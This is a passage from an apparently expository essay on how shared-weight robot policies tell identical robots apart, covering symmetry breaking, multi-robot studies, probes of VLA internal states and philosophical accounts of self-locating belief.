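### Breaking the tie

If the two robots have different labels, their commands become $\pi_\theta(h_t, 1)$ and $\pi_\theta(h_t, 2)$. These can differ even when the robots' histories match, so training can teach the policy that robot 1 goes first. If an installer gives both robots the label 1, matching histories again produce identical commands.

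Researchers who train teams of simulated agents by reinforcement learning often use one shared network, because it takes less training than many separate ones, and give it a label for the agent it is controlling. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Foerster, Assael and colleagues gave each agent its own index as an input so that agents with the same weights could specialise. They also noted that such agents can behave differently without an index, because they receive different observations.

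A difference in what the robots see can therefore replace the label. If one robot faces a window and the other a blank wall, a policy could learn that the robot facing the window waits. Real scenes always contain some difference, even if it is only a speck of dust on one lens, but a small difference may not be enough. If the policy's command changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in its input, two robots whose inputs differ by $\varepsilon$ get commands that differ by at most $L\varepsilon$. Two robots with almost the same view may then creep forward at almost the same speed and still get stuck.

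Starting at different times can also lead the robots to act differently. *Deterministic Leader Election in Anonymous Radio Networks* (2020) finds that when identical nodes share a radio channel and run the same deterministic program, only different wake-up times can break the symmetry between them. If one robot at the doorway starts a second late, it will see the other already moving and can let it through.

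Robots can also choose at random. Suppose that in each round each robot independently yields with probability $p$ and otherwise advances, and that they back off and try again if they make the same choice. Exactly one robot yields with probability

$$2p(1-p),$$

which is largest at $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$, where it equals one half. The average number of rounds is then $1/\tfrac{1}{2} = 2$. The chance that the robots are still stuck after ten rounds is $(1/2)^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. No number of rounds guarantees success, however. If one did, Aspnes points out, fixing the coin tosses in advance would give a deterministic solution, which the earlier result rules out.

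The average wait is shortest, at two rounds, when each robot yields with probability $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$, but a higher $p$ may be better if collisions are much worse than delays. Both robots advance at once an average of $(1-p)/2p$ times before one yields and the other goes. With $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$, this happens once in every two encounters on average. If each robot yields 80% of the time, it falls to once in eight, while the average wait rises only to about three rounds.

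Diffusion and flow-matching policies draw random noise whenever they choose an action, so they could break the tie without special design. But the two copies have to draw different noise. If both random number generators start from the same seed, the copies draw the same numbers and the proof applies again. The policy also has to use both options often enough. The block-pushing policies that Zhang and colleagues trained made 97.6% of their attempts in one direction. If two robots each yielded that often, they would need about 21 rounds on average to break the tie.

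A policy trained with squared error would average the demonstrations. If each robot had gone first in half of them, both would drive at half speed until they met.

### One model on three robots

In *CHORUS*, Doshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations by teams of mobile robots with arms, then ran a separate copy of the model for each robot. The robots exchange no messages, and each copy receives only its own robot's camera images and joint readings, plus a prompt that names the kind of robot and its role.

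Their largest test used a Kinova and two YAMs. The Kinova opens a door and moves out of the way, while the YAMs lift a laundry basket together and carry it through. One YAM has no rear-facing camera and can't see when the doorway is clear, so it has to take its cue from the other YAM. The robots succeeded in nine of ten attempts.

Doshi and colleagues also tested whether sharing weights makes a robot better at responding to its partner. A scripted YAM lifted a book and then moved it unexpectedly to the left or right, and a Kinova running the policy had to take it. The shared model recovered in 17 of 20 trials. A model trained only on the Kinova's data recovered in 9 of 20, and its main error was to reach for where the book had usually been. Doshi and colleagues suggest that training on both robots' views of each handover teaches the network more about how the partner behaves. The shared model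 also trained on more data, which could explain part of the gain. Because the YAM was scripted, only one copy of the policy was running, so the test did not require two copies to take different roles.

They write that a shared policy "must be able to identify which robot it is currently controlling", and they supply the prompt so that the network doesn't have to infer this from its observations. But neither the main text nor the appendix reports a test without the prompt. In the two-robot tasks, the partners were different kinds of robot with different cameras, so the images might well have been enough to identify them. The two YAMs are harder to tell apart, but they started each attempt from the same positions, held opposite ends of the basket and had different cameras. The prompt may have been necessary or may only have made training easier.

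### Copies without labels

In *CoRE*, Zhou, Qian and colleagues (2026) removed all labels identifying the task, the robot or its role. Every robot runs the same policy on its own camera images, depth measurements and joint readings. Zhou and colleagues assume that these inputs contain enough information to choose the right action.

Zhou and colleagues also question whether a fixed label is the right kind of information. During a handover, the same robot first holds the object, then offers it and finally lets go. Its role depends on the state of the handover, which can be seen in its camera images but can't be inferred from a fixed label. CoRE's network has four small modules, called experts, and a router that chooses a mixture of two for each planned action. During training, they compare how well each expert alone would have predicted the demonstrated action, and train the router to favour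 the better ones. In a simulated relay, the mixture changed in a similar way as each robot let go of the object.

The simulated tests included Camera Alignment, in which two arms hold a camera while a third holds up a piece of meat to be photographed, and Long Pipeline Delivery, in which four arms pass a shoe down a line. The table gives success rates for several ways of sharing weights:

| Policy | Label for each robot | Camera Alignment | Long Pipeline Delivery | Average of five tasks |
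|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate simple policy for each robot and task | Not needed | 19% | 0% | 14.0% |
| One simple policy for each task | No | 94% | 48% | 53.6% |
| One simple policy for all tasks | No | 98% | 0% | 40.4% |
| CHORUS, one policy for all tasks | Yes | 89% | 24% | 58.4% |
| CoRE, one policy for all tasks | No | 100% | 94% | 84.2% |

The second row is the most informative about labels. In the relay, a simple policy with no label controlled all four arms and succeeded nearly half the time. Each arm stands at a different place in the line, and the local views evidently gave the copies of the policy enough information to act differently. The separate policies did much worse even though each controlled only one arm, presumably because each had far less training data.

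CoRE and CHORUS differ in much more than the label, so CoRE's lead does not show that labels are harmful. For example, CoRE uses depth measurements, and without them its average falls to 72.4%. On two real arms, CoRE succeeded in 91.3% of attempts at five tasks and CHORUS in 56.0%. CoRE also handled interruptions better. When one arm paused for a second after every two seconds of a box-assembly task, CoRE completed 22 of 30 attempts and CHORUS completed 4.

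*Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* (2026), from the humanoid robot maker Figure, describes two humanoids that tidy a bedroom and make the bed together in under two minutes. They run one learned policy without exchanging messages, and each responds to the other's visible motion. Figure gives no success rate and doesn't say whether the robots received different prompts.

In Figure's earlier demonstration, *Helix* (February 2025), two humanoids with identical weights put away groceries under different prompts. One was told "Hand the bag of cookies to the robot on your right", and the other was told to receive the bag from the robot on its left. These prompts assign the roles, although Figure writes that the system needs no explicit role assignments. They don't have to name either robot, because "your right" refers to a different place for each one.

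### Identity and role

A robot's name and its part in a task are different pieces of information. Two research groups tested them separately in November 2026, in unrelated systems both called MAWAM. Both systems use one network, rather than separate copies, to predict the whole team's future camera images and actions together. This joint prediction can settle which robot goes first, but the network still has to match each set of images and commands to the right robot and give each robot its own part.

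*MAWAM*, a system from NVIDIA (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), gives each robot an identity code and a role label. The identity code marks which camera views come from the same robot. The researchers reassigned these codes at random during training so that no code could become associated with a particular job. The role label indicates the job, and several robots can share one.

They then gave every arm the same role label. Success fell from 78% to 0% on Place Food, in which one arm holds up a lid while another puts meat under it, and from 100% to 8% on Camera Alignment. In Camera Alignment, the arms still lifted the camera in 74 of 100 attempts but lifted the meat in only 8. When only the two arms that hold the camera shared a label, success stayed at 100%. Arms with the same job can therefore share a label, as long as each keeps its own views and commands.

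This agrees with a distinction in the theory of identical processors. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) points out that electing a leader from a group of more than two can leave the followers indistinguishable, whereas full symmetry breaking gives every member a different identifier. A team of robots likewise needs to distinguish its members only as far as its task requires.

The 8% is hard to reconcile with the results for CoRE. Both studies took Camera Alignment from the same benchmark, yet Zhou and colleagues' policies nearly always succeeded without role labels. The arms' views must therefore have contained enough information to tell the jobs apart, at least with the cameras in that study. The NVIDIA network evidently did not learn to use that information, perhaps because it could rely on role labels during training or because its cameras were arranged differently. Removing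 a label shows how much a particular network depends on it, which may be much more than the task requires.

In *MAWAM*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence. They gave each robot a written role instruction, such as to grasp the right end of a tray, and a numerical code for its identity and role. The full system succeeded in 66%, 88% and 91% of attempts on three simulated tasks. Without the role instructions, it failed every attempt. With the instructions but without the codes, it succeeded in 20% of attempts on one task and none on the others.

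Tang and colleagues argue that only the instruction distinguishes the roles in a team of identical robots. But the robots differ in one of the three tasks, where a one-armed Panda always holds a spring-loaded door open while a two-armed ALOHA puts a pot inside. The system still failed without the instructions, even though the type of body was enough to determine each robot's role.

A robot's part in a task can also depend on its partner's progress. In the shoe relay, Fan and colleagues froze one arm for 16 control steps just after it released the shoe. The next arm delayed its start by a median of 12 steps, and the arms succeeded in 99% of attempts. In a version where the arms could not use one another's internal states, the median delay was 6 steps and the success rate was 44%.

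### Finding one's own arm by moving it

Cameras can show a robot two identical arms without showing which one it controls. The overhead video of the cup and the two robots has this problem. If engineers have measured the camera's position, software can calculate where the robot's own arm should appear, as Hu and colleagues' "robot-aware" controller did. Without that measurement, a policy can send commands and check which arm moves to match them.

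The reasoning is the same as for inferring an unknown body from its movements, except that the policy now knows how its arm responds and has to find the arm. Suppose each arm moves left or right at random, and the camera measures the direction correctly 90% of the time. The arm that the policy controls will appear to follow its command in 90% of movements, and the other arm will match by coincidence in 50%. If the left arm matches the command and the right arm does not, the odds that the policy controls the left arm rise by a factor of

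$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.1} = 9.$$

The odds in favour of the left arm rise when only the left arm matches and fall by the same factor when only the right arm does. If both arms match or neither does, the odds stay the same. Starting from even odds, the policy needs seven or eight movements on average to reach odds of 729 to 1 in favour of the correct arm, unless camera errors mislead it first.

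In *Using Probabilistic Reasoning over Time to Self-Recognize* (2009), Kevin Gold and Brian Scassellati describe a humanoid robot, Nico, that compared three explanations for the motion of each thing in view: it was part of Nico and followed Nico's motor commands, it was something else that moved by itself, or it was inanimate. Nico learned what to expect under each explanation by moving its arm for four minutes, without any information about what the arm looked like. It then classified its reflection in a mirror as itself and a nearby experimenter as another agent.

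Gold and Scassellati also had a person copy Nico's movements. After watching the person move independently for as little as five seconds, the robot still classified them as another agent throughout a minute of copying. This is because the odds in the calculation above don't change while both candidates match the commands, so the earlier evidence still counts.

In *Robot Self/Other Distinction*, Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020) used a neural network to learn how a humanoid's commands change what it sees and feels. The robot accumulated evidence from its prediction errors. It recognised itself in a mirror and could distinguish its own movements from another robot's. The second task is closer to the case of two identical arms.

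This method can fail when two robots run copies of the same policy. If both copies receive the same inputs and choose their test movements deterministically, they send the same commands. Both arms then match each copy's commands, so repeating the test never shows either copy which arm it controls. The copies need independent random movements or some other difference, as they did at the doorway.

Identifying which arm it controls doesn't determine a copy's role in the task. A copy that has identified its arm as the left one can follow the instruction "the left arm takes the cup". But if the instruction is "one of you take the cup", both copies may reach for the cup at once, even if each has correctly identified its arm.

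## Whether the network's internal states identify the body

Researchers can examine a network's internal states for signs that the policy distinguishes one robot from others. A robot's success at a task doesn't show this, because the policy may have used a movement that suits every body, or the controller may have adjusted the movement for that robot. The internal states are the long lists of numbers that each layer computes from the images, the instruction and any joint readings while the policy runs. Software can record them and check whether they indicate which robot is in use. Even if they do, the network may not use that information to choose its actions, and it may have no way of reporting it.

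### Reading a property from a network

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal states. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) used probes to read facts from OpenVLA, such as whether the arm had grasped a bowl. They ran OpenVLA in simulation until it had succeeded five times at each of ten tasks. At every step they saved 4,096 numbers from each of 33 points in the network, along with the true facts from the simulator. They then trained probes for each point, without changing OpenVLA's weights, and tested them on attempts not used in training. Accuracy was above 90% at most points.

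To look for the robot's identity, researchers use robot names in place of these facts. If $h$ is the internal state, a linear probe calculates a score for each robot $b$ and picks the robot with the highest:

$$\hat b = \arg\max_b\,(w_b \cdot h + c_b).$$

Training adjusts the weights $w_b$ and the constants $c_b$. A nonlinear probe, such as a random forest (many decision trees that vote), can also detect patterns that no weighted sum captures.

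A network computes $h$ from its inputs, so $h$ can't contain more information about the body than they do. A successful probe shows that the network has kept some of this information, which may have been obvious in the inputs. *Measuring Cross-Embodiment Transfer Without Fooling Yourself* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that identified five Open X-Embodiment robots from a published VLA's internal states. Its accuracy was 100% at every layer, compared with 20% for guessing. But the same kind of probe scored 100% on the camera images alone, shrunk to eight pixels by eight. Each robot had its own laboratory, so coarse patches of colour were enough to identify it.

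A probe can also fail when the internal states do identify the robot. In another test on the same VLA, software removed from the internal states everything that a linear probe could use to identify the robot. The linear probe's accuracy fell to 8%, but a nonlinear probe was still right 72% of the time. *DexLatentWorld* (2026) describes a system that learns "latent actions", compact codes for movements that different robots can share. It reports that a linear probe picked the right robot out of 11 only 26.6% of the time from these codes, compared with 85.3% from the network's visual features. The robot is evidently harder to identify from the codes, but a nonlinear probe might have done better.

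### From the motion to the body

The July 2026 preprint *Task Representations Sufficient for Control Cannot Hide the Robot Body* argues that some networks' internal states necessarily identify the body. Let $z$ be an internal state that contains enough information to predict the robot's achieved motion $y$, such as its actual velocity. If $y$ identifies the body that produced it, then $z$ must identify the body too.

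The proof combines a decoder and a classifier. The decoder $g$ predicts the motion from $z$ with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$. The classifier $\psi$ predicts the body from the true motion and is correct with probability $a$. Applying the classifier to the decoder's output gives $\psi(g(z))$, a "composed probe" that predicts the body from $z$ alone. The best possible probe of $z$ must be at least as accurate as this one.

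The composed probe may be less accurate than $\psi$, because the decoder's predictions are slightly wrong. An error changes the answer only if it carries the motion across one of the classifier's boundaries between bodies. For any distance $t$, that requires either a true motion within $t$ of a boundary or a prediction error of at least $t$. Let $\delta(t)$ be the probability that the motion is that close to a boundary. Markov's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the probability of such a large error to $\varepsilon/t^2$. If the bodies are equally common, the best probe's accuracy is therefore at least

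$$a - \delta(t) - \frac{\varepsilon}{t^2}.$$

For example, suppose the classifier is right 90% of the time, 5% of motions lie within 0.1 m/s of a boundary, and the mean squared error is 0.0005. The last term is then also 5%, so some probe of $z$ must identify the body at least 80% of the time.

This limit holds however the network computes $z$. Engineers sometimes try to hide the body by training a second network, called an adversary, to identify it from $z$, while training the first network to make the adversary fail. According to the theorem, this training cannot reduce the best probe's accuracy below the limit while the motion remains this predictable.

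The preprint tests the idea on simulated robots with four, six and eight legs. A linear probe identified the robot from its achieved velocity 37% of the time, barely above the 33% expected by chance, but a random forest was right 90% of the time. Forward velocity varied more in the robots with fewer legs, with a standard deviation of 0.229 for four legs, 0.156 for six and 0.090 for eight. A linear probe can respond to whether a velocity is high or low, but this doesn't distinguish the robots well because the less steady one is sometimes faster than the steadier one and sometimes slower. On three types of arm, the linear probe scored 34% and the random forest 86%.

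The preprint also made the state coarser by sorting its values into a few groups and keeping only the group's number, or symbol. The table shows the effect on the legged robots:

| State | Nonlinear probe's accuracy | Task signal kept |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 89% | 100% |
| 64 symbols | 47% | 99% |
| 8 symbols | 40% | 89% |
| 2 symbols | 37% | 59% |

The wobble that identifies a robot is evidently a fine detail that contributes little to the task signal. The preprint concludes that a planner's messages to different robots' controllers must be coarse to hide which body is being controlled. A message such as "reached the target" can be true whether or not the robot wobbled on the way.

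### How much the proof explains

The available version of the preprint's web page doesn't make clear who wrote it, but the reference list of *Measuring Cross-Embodiment Transfer Without Fooling Yourself* names A. Shojaei as the author and calls the two works companion papers. That paper also lists scores for transfer to five arms: 0.199 with body information hidden and 0.042 with it leaked. The difference of 0.157 matches the one in the July preprint on action interfaces. All three papers therefore probably report on one research programme, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

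The composed-probe argument is sound, but it guaranteed little in the one case where the preprint calculated the probe's accuracy. The classifier identified the legged robot 91% of the time from its true motion but only 58% of the time from the decoded motion, even though the decoder accounted for 94% of the variation in the motion. A direct probe of the same network's internal state was right 99% of the time. The proof therefore does not require the network to hold most of the information that the direct probe could read.

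A control with untrained networks suggests that the rest came from the robots' separate encoders. The three robots have 46, 64 and 82 sensor readings, so each needs its own encoder, a small network that converts its readings into the shared state. When these encoders had random weights and no training, a nonlinear probe still identified the robot 100% of the time, and a linear one 86%. Each random encoder leaves its own pattern in the output, as a robot-specific stem can, so the experimenter introduced the robot's identity into the shared state by connecting each robot to its own encoder. A perfect probe score therefore can't by itself show that a network has learned to identify its body.

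The wobble may come from the gait policy rather than the body. Each legged robot walked with a separately trained policy, and training the same robot twice might produce two gaits that a random forest could tell apart. Comparing several gaits on one robot would show how much of the 90% comes from the body.

The preprint's title also overstates what the theorem proves. In the preprint, "sufficient for control" means sufficient to predict the achieved motion, including any wobble, but a policy may need only enough information to choose a good command. LAP-3B can output "five centimetres forward" for two arms without predicting how much each will wobble on the way. The policy needs to distinguish the bodies only if they need different commands, which is the mutual-information condition again. The preprint acknowledges that the limit is lower when the goal doesn't depend on the body.

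The conflict between accuracy and hiding a property is well established outside robotics. Suppose 80% of robot A's correct moves are to the right, but only 30% of robot B's, and a network must choose a direction from a state that contains no information about the robot. It then moves right with the same probability $p$ for both. Its error rate is at least $|0.8-p|$ on A and $|0.3-p|$ on B, so the two error rates add up to at least 50 percentage points for any $p$. Zhao and Gordon proved a general version in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, a 2019 paper that the preprint cites. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) studies which combinations of accuracy and invariance any representation can achieve. The preprint applies this kind of reasoning to robots with different sensors, and offers a measure of how much their motion reveals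 about which robot is moving. The measure takes little compute and can be used before training an encoder.

### Information that doesn't control the action

Studies of VLAs have found that probes can read information that has little effect on what the robot does. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested four policies in simulated scenes with several objects within reach. They left each scene unchanged but altered the instruction to name a different object. The policies still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and for the newly named one in at most 13%. Yet linear probes could accurately read the newly named object from the policies' internal states. Information about the body could likewise be readable from a network's internal states while some other cue determines the movement.

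To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change something inside it and observe the actions. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked the connections through which the action-producing stage of a VLA receives information. When they cut π0.5's action stage off from the images, its success rates on four sets of simulated tasks fell from 94–99.5% to 0–4%. When they cut it off from the instruction instead, success stayed above 96% on three of the sets. OpenVLA failed every attempt when its action stage was cut off from the instruction. These tests show which inputs a policy depends on, but not what information it takes from an image, which contains both the robot and the objects it handles.

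A more precise method is steering, which changes an internal state in a chosen direction. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, first trained linear probes on four VLAs. In all four, the probes accounted for at least 81% of the variation in the gripper's position. OpenVLA receives no joint readings, so it must have inferred the position from the camera image. A network could encode this position without distinguishing a Franka from a YAM.

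Buurmeijer and colleagues then used probes to steer π0.5 on a real arm. The unmodified policy picked up a mug of coffee by its handle in 14% of attempts and otherwise by the rim, with a finger in the coffee. With steering, it used the handle in 74%. In another test, the arm had to choose between a banana and a metal fork for a blender. It chose the banana in 52% of attempts without steering and 100% with it. They tested steering as well as prediction because, they point out, being able to predict a feature from an internal state doesn't establish that changing the state will change the behaviour.

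In *The Robot Is Not Its Description*, Malladi, Sangwan and colleagues (2026) studied MetaMorph policies, which receive a description of the robot's body. They rewrote the descriptions and coordinates of 80 familiar simulated robots in physically equivalent terms, for instance by reversing which direction counts as positive for a joint. The policies' score dropped from 4,030.6 to 51.6, far below their 1,489.6 on 98 robots they had never controlled.

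Changing the coordinates of the joint readings and torques alone caused this collapse, but changing only the features derived from the description did not. A policy that used the description to work out which way each joint turns should have adapted when both changed together. These policies had apparently learned one set of conventions and kept applying it even when the description indicated another.

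### Exchanging one body's signal for another's

The most direct test would replace the internal signal for one body with another's and check whether the robot's actions change to match. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) did something similar with tasks, recording a VLA's internal states during one task and copying them into the network while it attempted a different task in a different scene. π0.5 followed the movements of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The rate was lower for SmolVLA (52.1%) and GR00T N1.5 (57.0%).

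The copied states contained a particular movement rather than a general idea of the task. In tests on a real UR10e arm, Grant and colleagues moved the target object 10 to 15 cm from its original position before copying the states. In all 50 attempts the arm went to the original position, where it closed on nothing or picked up whatever block was there.

A test of whether the network's internal states identify the body therefore has to change the signal that identifies the robot without copying the whole movement. Suppose a network trained on robots A and B, which have opposite sign conventions, is controlling B. The cup is 1 cm to the right, so the correct command is −1 cm. The experimenter has also recorded the network controlling A with a cup 3 cm to the right, when it output +3 cm.

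The experimenter first averages the network's internal states over many scenes for each robot, using the same rooms and cup positions for both. The difference between the averages, $\mu_A - \mu_B$, is an estimate of the signal that distinguishes the robots. The experimenter then adds it to the state $h$ while the network controls B:

$$h' = h + (\mu_A - \mu_B).$$

If the network uses this signal to set the sign convention, the command should change from −1 cm to +1 cm, because the network would apply A's convention to the position of B's cup. Copying A's entire internal state might instead produce +3 cm, but that would show only that the copied state already contained A's command.

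The test needs controls. A random change of the same size should not reverse the command. The rooms must match, because otherwise the signal could represent A's dark table instead of A's body. If the command stays at −1 cm, the network may still use information about the body held in another layer, or in a form that a difference between averages doesn't capture.

None of these VLA studies included this test. Grant and colleagues list six other studies that intervene inside VLAs, including the one by Buurmeijer and colleagues. Their interventions change things like speed, grip and the choice of object, but none replaces one robot's identity with another's. The July preprint on action interfaces came closer by swapping the robot in rendered images, but this changed the input rather than an internal signal.

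*Cross-Embodiment Robot Foundation World Models with Latent Actions* (October 2026) describes a network that predicts video from a picture of one body and a latent action taken from another. In its examples, the same latent action moves a robot's right gripper and a person's right hand up and to the right. This replaces the movement and keeps the body, while the proposed test does the reverse. *Embodiment-Classifier Guidance* (October 2026) trains a separate classifier to distinguish an original body from a new one, then uses it to adjust the actions of π0 without changing its weights. The classifier's signal about the body affects the actions, but it comes from outside the policy, so the method doesn't show whether π0 has such a signal of its own.

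### Asking a model what body it has

Most VLAs output commands rather than sentences, so researchers can't ask them about their bodies, but a general language model can answer such questions. In *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Robots* (2025, first titled *Sensorimotor features of self-awareness in multimodal large language models*), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sensor data from a small wheeled robot, including camera images, position, speed, acceleration and distances to nearby obstacles. They avoided words such as "sensor" that might give away the answer, and called the distance scanner's readings "proximity to obstacles". They repeatedly asked the model what kind of thing it was, how big it was, how it moved and what surrounded it, each time including its earlier answers.

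A second language model scored the answers from 0 to 5. At first Gemini described itself as a "static sensing unit", which scored 0 for identity. It soon settled on descriptions of a mobile indoor robot, which scored about 4, and it averaged 3.27 over the whole run. Its size estimates were off by an average of 41% to 56% in each dimension. Without the camera, the identity score fell to 1.66, and the model repeatedly described itself as a hovering inspection drone. Without its earlier answers, the scores jumped between 0 and 5.

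These answers show that the model could extract information about the body from the sensor data and put it into words. A probe's success doesn't show this, because the researcher supplies the possible answers and trains the probe to match internal states to them. A model that can describe its body may also be able to use the description for other purposes, such as working out that a wheeled robot can't climb stairs.

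But the answers had no influence on how the robot moved, because a separate mapping and navigation program drove the robot. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' statistical analysis suggests that the model's answers about what it was influenced its answers about how it moved more than the reverse. This relation between two sets of written answers doesn't show that either set helps to control a body.

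The study also used only one robot. A model that answered "small wheeled robot" whenever it received indoor sensor data would have done well, so repeating the test on a drone and a walking robot would be more informative. The model might give the same answers about a recording from somebody else's robot, since describing the machine that produced some data doesn't require controlling it. A stronger experiment would have one model both drive and describe the robot, then give it misleading evidence about its body. If the model described itself as a drone but kept steering correctly around the furniture, its description and its control would evidently depend on different information.

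## Whether information about the body is a belief about oneself

Gemini's description of a small wheeled robot was roughly correct, but describing a robot correctly is not the same as having a belief about oneself. In the supermarket, Perry had correct information about the messy shopper several laps before he formed a belief about himself as himself (a *de se* belief). Similarly, a policy could contain much information about the body it controls without having a *de se* belief. Whether it has one depends partly on what the belief would be about.

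### Weights, running copies and whole robots

Suppose the YAM at one of the two tables has a bent finger and the Franka at the other does not. If the subject of the belief is the network's weights, "my finger is bent" is true at one table and false at the other, because the same weights control both arms. The weights also stay fixed while the robots work, so they never record what either camera shows.

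One could reply that the weights have many bodies. In *Acting Without Me*, Cappelen and Dever argue similarly that a company such as Apple acts when it announces a new phone, even though it has no clear location or body in the usual sense and the things it controls can change constantly. But a company passes information between its parts, so sales figures from one country can affect a price in another. Two copies of a policy exchange no information unless engineers connect them, and no decision draws on both the bent finger and the straight one. In this respect the weights are more like the design that members of a species share than like a company.

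Engineers could connect the copies, but they would then have to keep track of which information belongs to which body. Anderson and Perlis, in *The roots of self-awareness*, imagine a team of rescue robots that can all use one another's perceptions and stored beliefs. One robot has to run from an approaching train, while another has to keep still because a tiger is nearby. If the robots pool these beliefs without marking whose they are, the robot facing the train may keep still.

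A running copy is a better candidate for the subject. It receives one robot's camera images, may store that robot's history, and sends commands that move that robot. Its body is whichever robot it is connected to, and that can change. If an engineer switches a copy from the YAM to the Franka without restarting it, any record in its memory of the YAM's bent finger no longer describes the arm it controls.

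The subject of the belief could also be the whole robot, including the arm, the controller and whichever weights are loaded. This changes the answer for information stored outside the network. LAP-3B never receives the file that contains the YAM's link lengths, so a running copy has no information about them, but the whole robot does. The robot would also remain the same subject when new weights gave it a new policy, whereas a running copy lasts only until its execution ends. Robotics does not settle which choice is right, but the running copy is the natural one for questions about what a network represents.

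### Facts that nobody has to represent

In *Thought Without Representation* (1986), Perry describes the inhabitants of Z-land, who spend their whole lives there and never think about anywhere else. They say "it is raining now", never "it is raining here now", and Perry suggests that their thoughts could leave out the place too. What they say is true only if it is raining in Z-land, but no word in the sentence stands for Z-land. Philosophers call such a missing element an unarticulated constituent. The Z-landers can still take umbrellas at the right times, because the rain they see falls where they are about to walk. Prosser, who retells the example in *Why Are Indexicals Essential?* (2015), adds that in principle the missing element can also be the thinker, as when someone thinks "the cup is near" without thinking whom it is near to.

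A network's command "five centimetres forward" is right or wrong only for a particular gripper, but no part of the command stands for that gripper. Fixed wiring can supply this missing element, because the cable determines which gripper moves. Millikan's *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* makes a similar point about honeybees. A bee's dance shows the direction of nectar relative to the hive and the sun, but it has no element that a bee could vary to give the direction relative to the moon instead. Millikan suspects that human intentions usually do not represent the person who has them, since they guide only that person's actions.

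Cross-embodiment weights move between bodies, so they are more like a Z-lander who travels. When the traveller says "it is raining now", the sentence is true if it is raining where they are. So looking out of the window and taking an umbrella works as well abroad as at home, just as one set of weights works on any number of identical Franka arms.

A traveller who boards a plane in the rain and still thinks "it is raining" on arrival is relying on information from another place, and may carry an umbrella through sunshine. A running copy of the policy has the same problem if it keeps its memory when an engineer switches it to another arm. Its record of a bent finger does not indicate which arm it came from, because the copy had only one arm before the switch.

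A new kind of body causes a different problem. If the rain in the new country is acid and people there have to stay indoors, the traveller needs information that varies with the country. "The rain is acid" is enough, and "the rain here is acid" adds nothing as long as the traveller thinks about only one place. Similarly, if the YAM and the Franka need different commands and nothing downstream adjusts those commands, the policy needs an internal state that differs between the two robots. That state can represent six joints without representing "I have six joints", because the cable still determines whose joints they are.

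### A name in the right place

A robot label is a third-person name, although being a name makes it look more like self-reference. If there is only one Kinova arm in a building, for example, anyone can use the label "Kinova" for it. In the supermarket case, a third-person name was not enough, because Perry also needed the belief "I am John Perry". But a policy that receives the label "Kinova" can produce the right movements for a Kinova without the further input "I am the Kinova".

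One interpretation is that action needs no *de se* belief, and a third-person name is enough if it has the right effect on the commands. Another is that the input slot already serves as "I", and the name only completes the sentence. The same word has a different effect in an instruction such as "hand the cup to the Kinova", where it names the robot that should receive the cup. A well-trained policy on a YAM should not respond by moving as if it were a Kinova.

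Anderson and Perlis examine this choice with an imaginary robot, JP-B4, that is leaking oil. Its database contains the sentence "JP-B4 is leaking oil". Its rules imply that a leaking robot needs repair and that JP-B4 should get any robot that needs repair to the repair shop. The procedure is to find the robot, grab it and tow it.

Adding the sentence "I am leaking oil" does not help, because the procedure then looks for a robot called "I" and reports that it can't find one. Anderson and Perlis instead add a check at the start of the procedure. If the name is "JP-B4", the robot drives to the shop. For any other name, it finds, grabs and tows that robot as before. The sentence "JP-B4 is leaking oil" now has the right effect. The robot could even use "I" correctly in English by saying "I am leaking oil" whenever its database contains that fact about JP-B4. They conclude that the word "I" is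 neither necessary nor sufficient, and that what matters is whether a symbol is connected in the right way to the parts of the system that produce action.

This supports the first interpretation only if a *de se* belief needs a special word. The check gives one name a role that no other name has, and that role might make it a name for oneself. The role is easier to see if an engineer loads the program unchanged onto a second robot, KQ-C5. When KQ-C5 detects oil under JP-B4, it drives itself to the repair shop. When KQ-C5 leaks, it tries to find, grab and tow KQ-C5.

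The engineer would make the program work on any robot by replacing the fixed name in the check with a variable that each installer fills in. The label slot of a cross-embodiment policy is such a variable. It is the same in every copy of the policy but refers to a different robot in each, just as the word "I" refers to a different person depending on who says it.

But JP-B4, unlike most labelled policies, also has names for other robots. It stores facts under those names, so it doesn't drive to the shop every time it detects oil. A policy with one slot for one robot doesn't store facts this way. Its label is more like a calculator's setting for degrees or radians. The wrong setting gives wrong answers, and the setting affects every answer, but it doesn't attach a fact to anything.

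A false label shows how the interpretations differ. Perry imagines a man named Heimson who believes he is David Hume. De Ponte's *Demystifying the Myth* uses Heimson and Hume to explain Perry's distinction between what people believe and how they believe it. The two men believe different things in the same way, since each thinks "I am Hume" about himself. Suppose two copies of a network have the label "Kinova", but one controls a Kinova and the other a YAM. If the label means "I am a Kinova", the copies resemble Hume and Heimson. If the label is only a setting, the copy on the YAM has the wrong setting but no false belief about who it is.

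### Ball's argument against indexical thoughts

An indexical is a word, such as "I", "now" or "that", whose reference depends on context according to a fixed rule. If the label slot works like "I", it seems to be an indexical inside a machine. Ball argues in *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts?* that a mind that works by computation has no use for indexicals.

Ball starts from what a reasoning mechanism must do to infer from "Rex is a dog" and "Rex is hungry" that some dog is hungry. It must treat the two occurrences of "Rex" as the same symbol, and it must not treat symbols for different things as the same. Ball then supposes that the mind contains an indexical "that". Someone points at one animal and thinks "that is a cat", then points at another and thinks "that is a dog". If both thoughts contain the same symbol, the mechanism will conclude that something is both a cat and a dog. If they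 contain different symbols, it avoids the mistake, but there is little reason to regard them as one indexical rather than two names.

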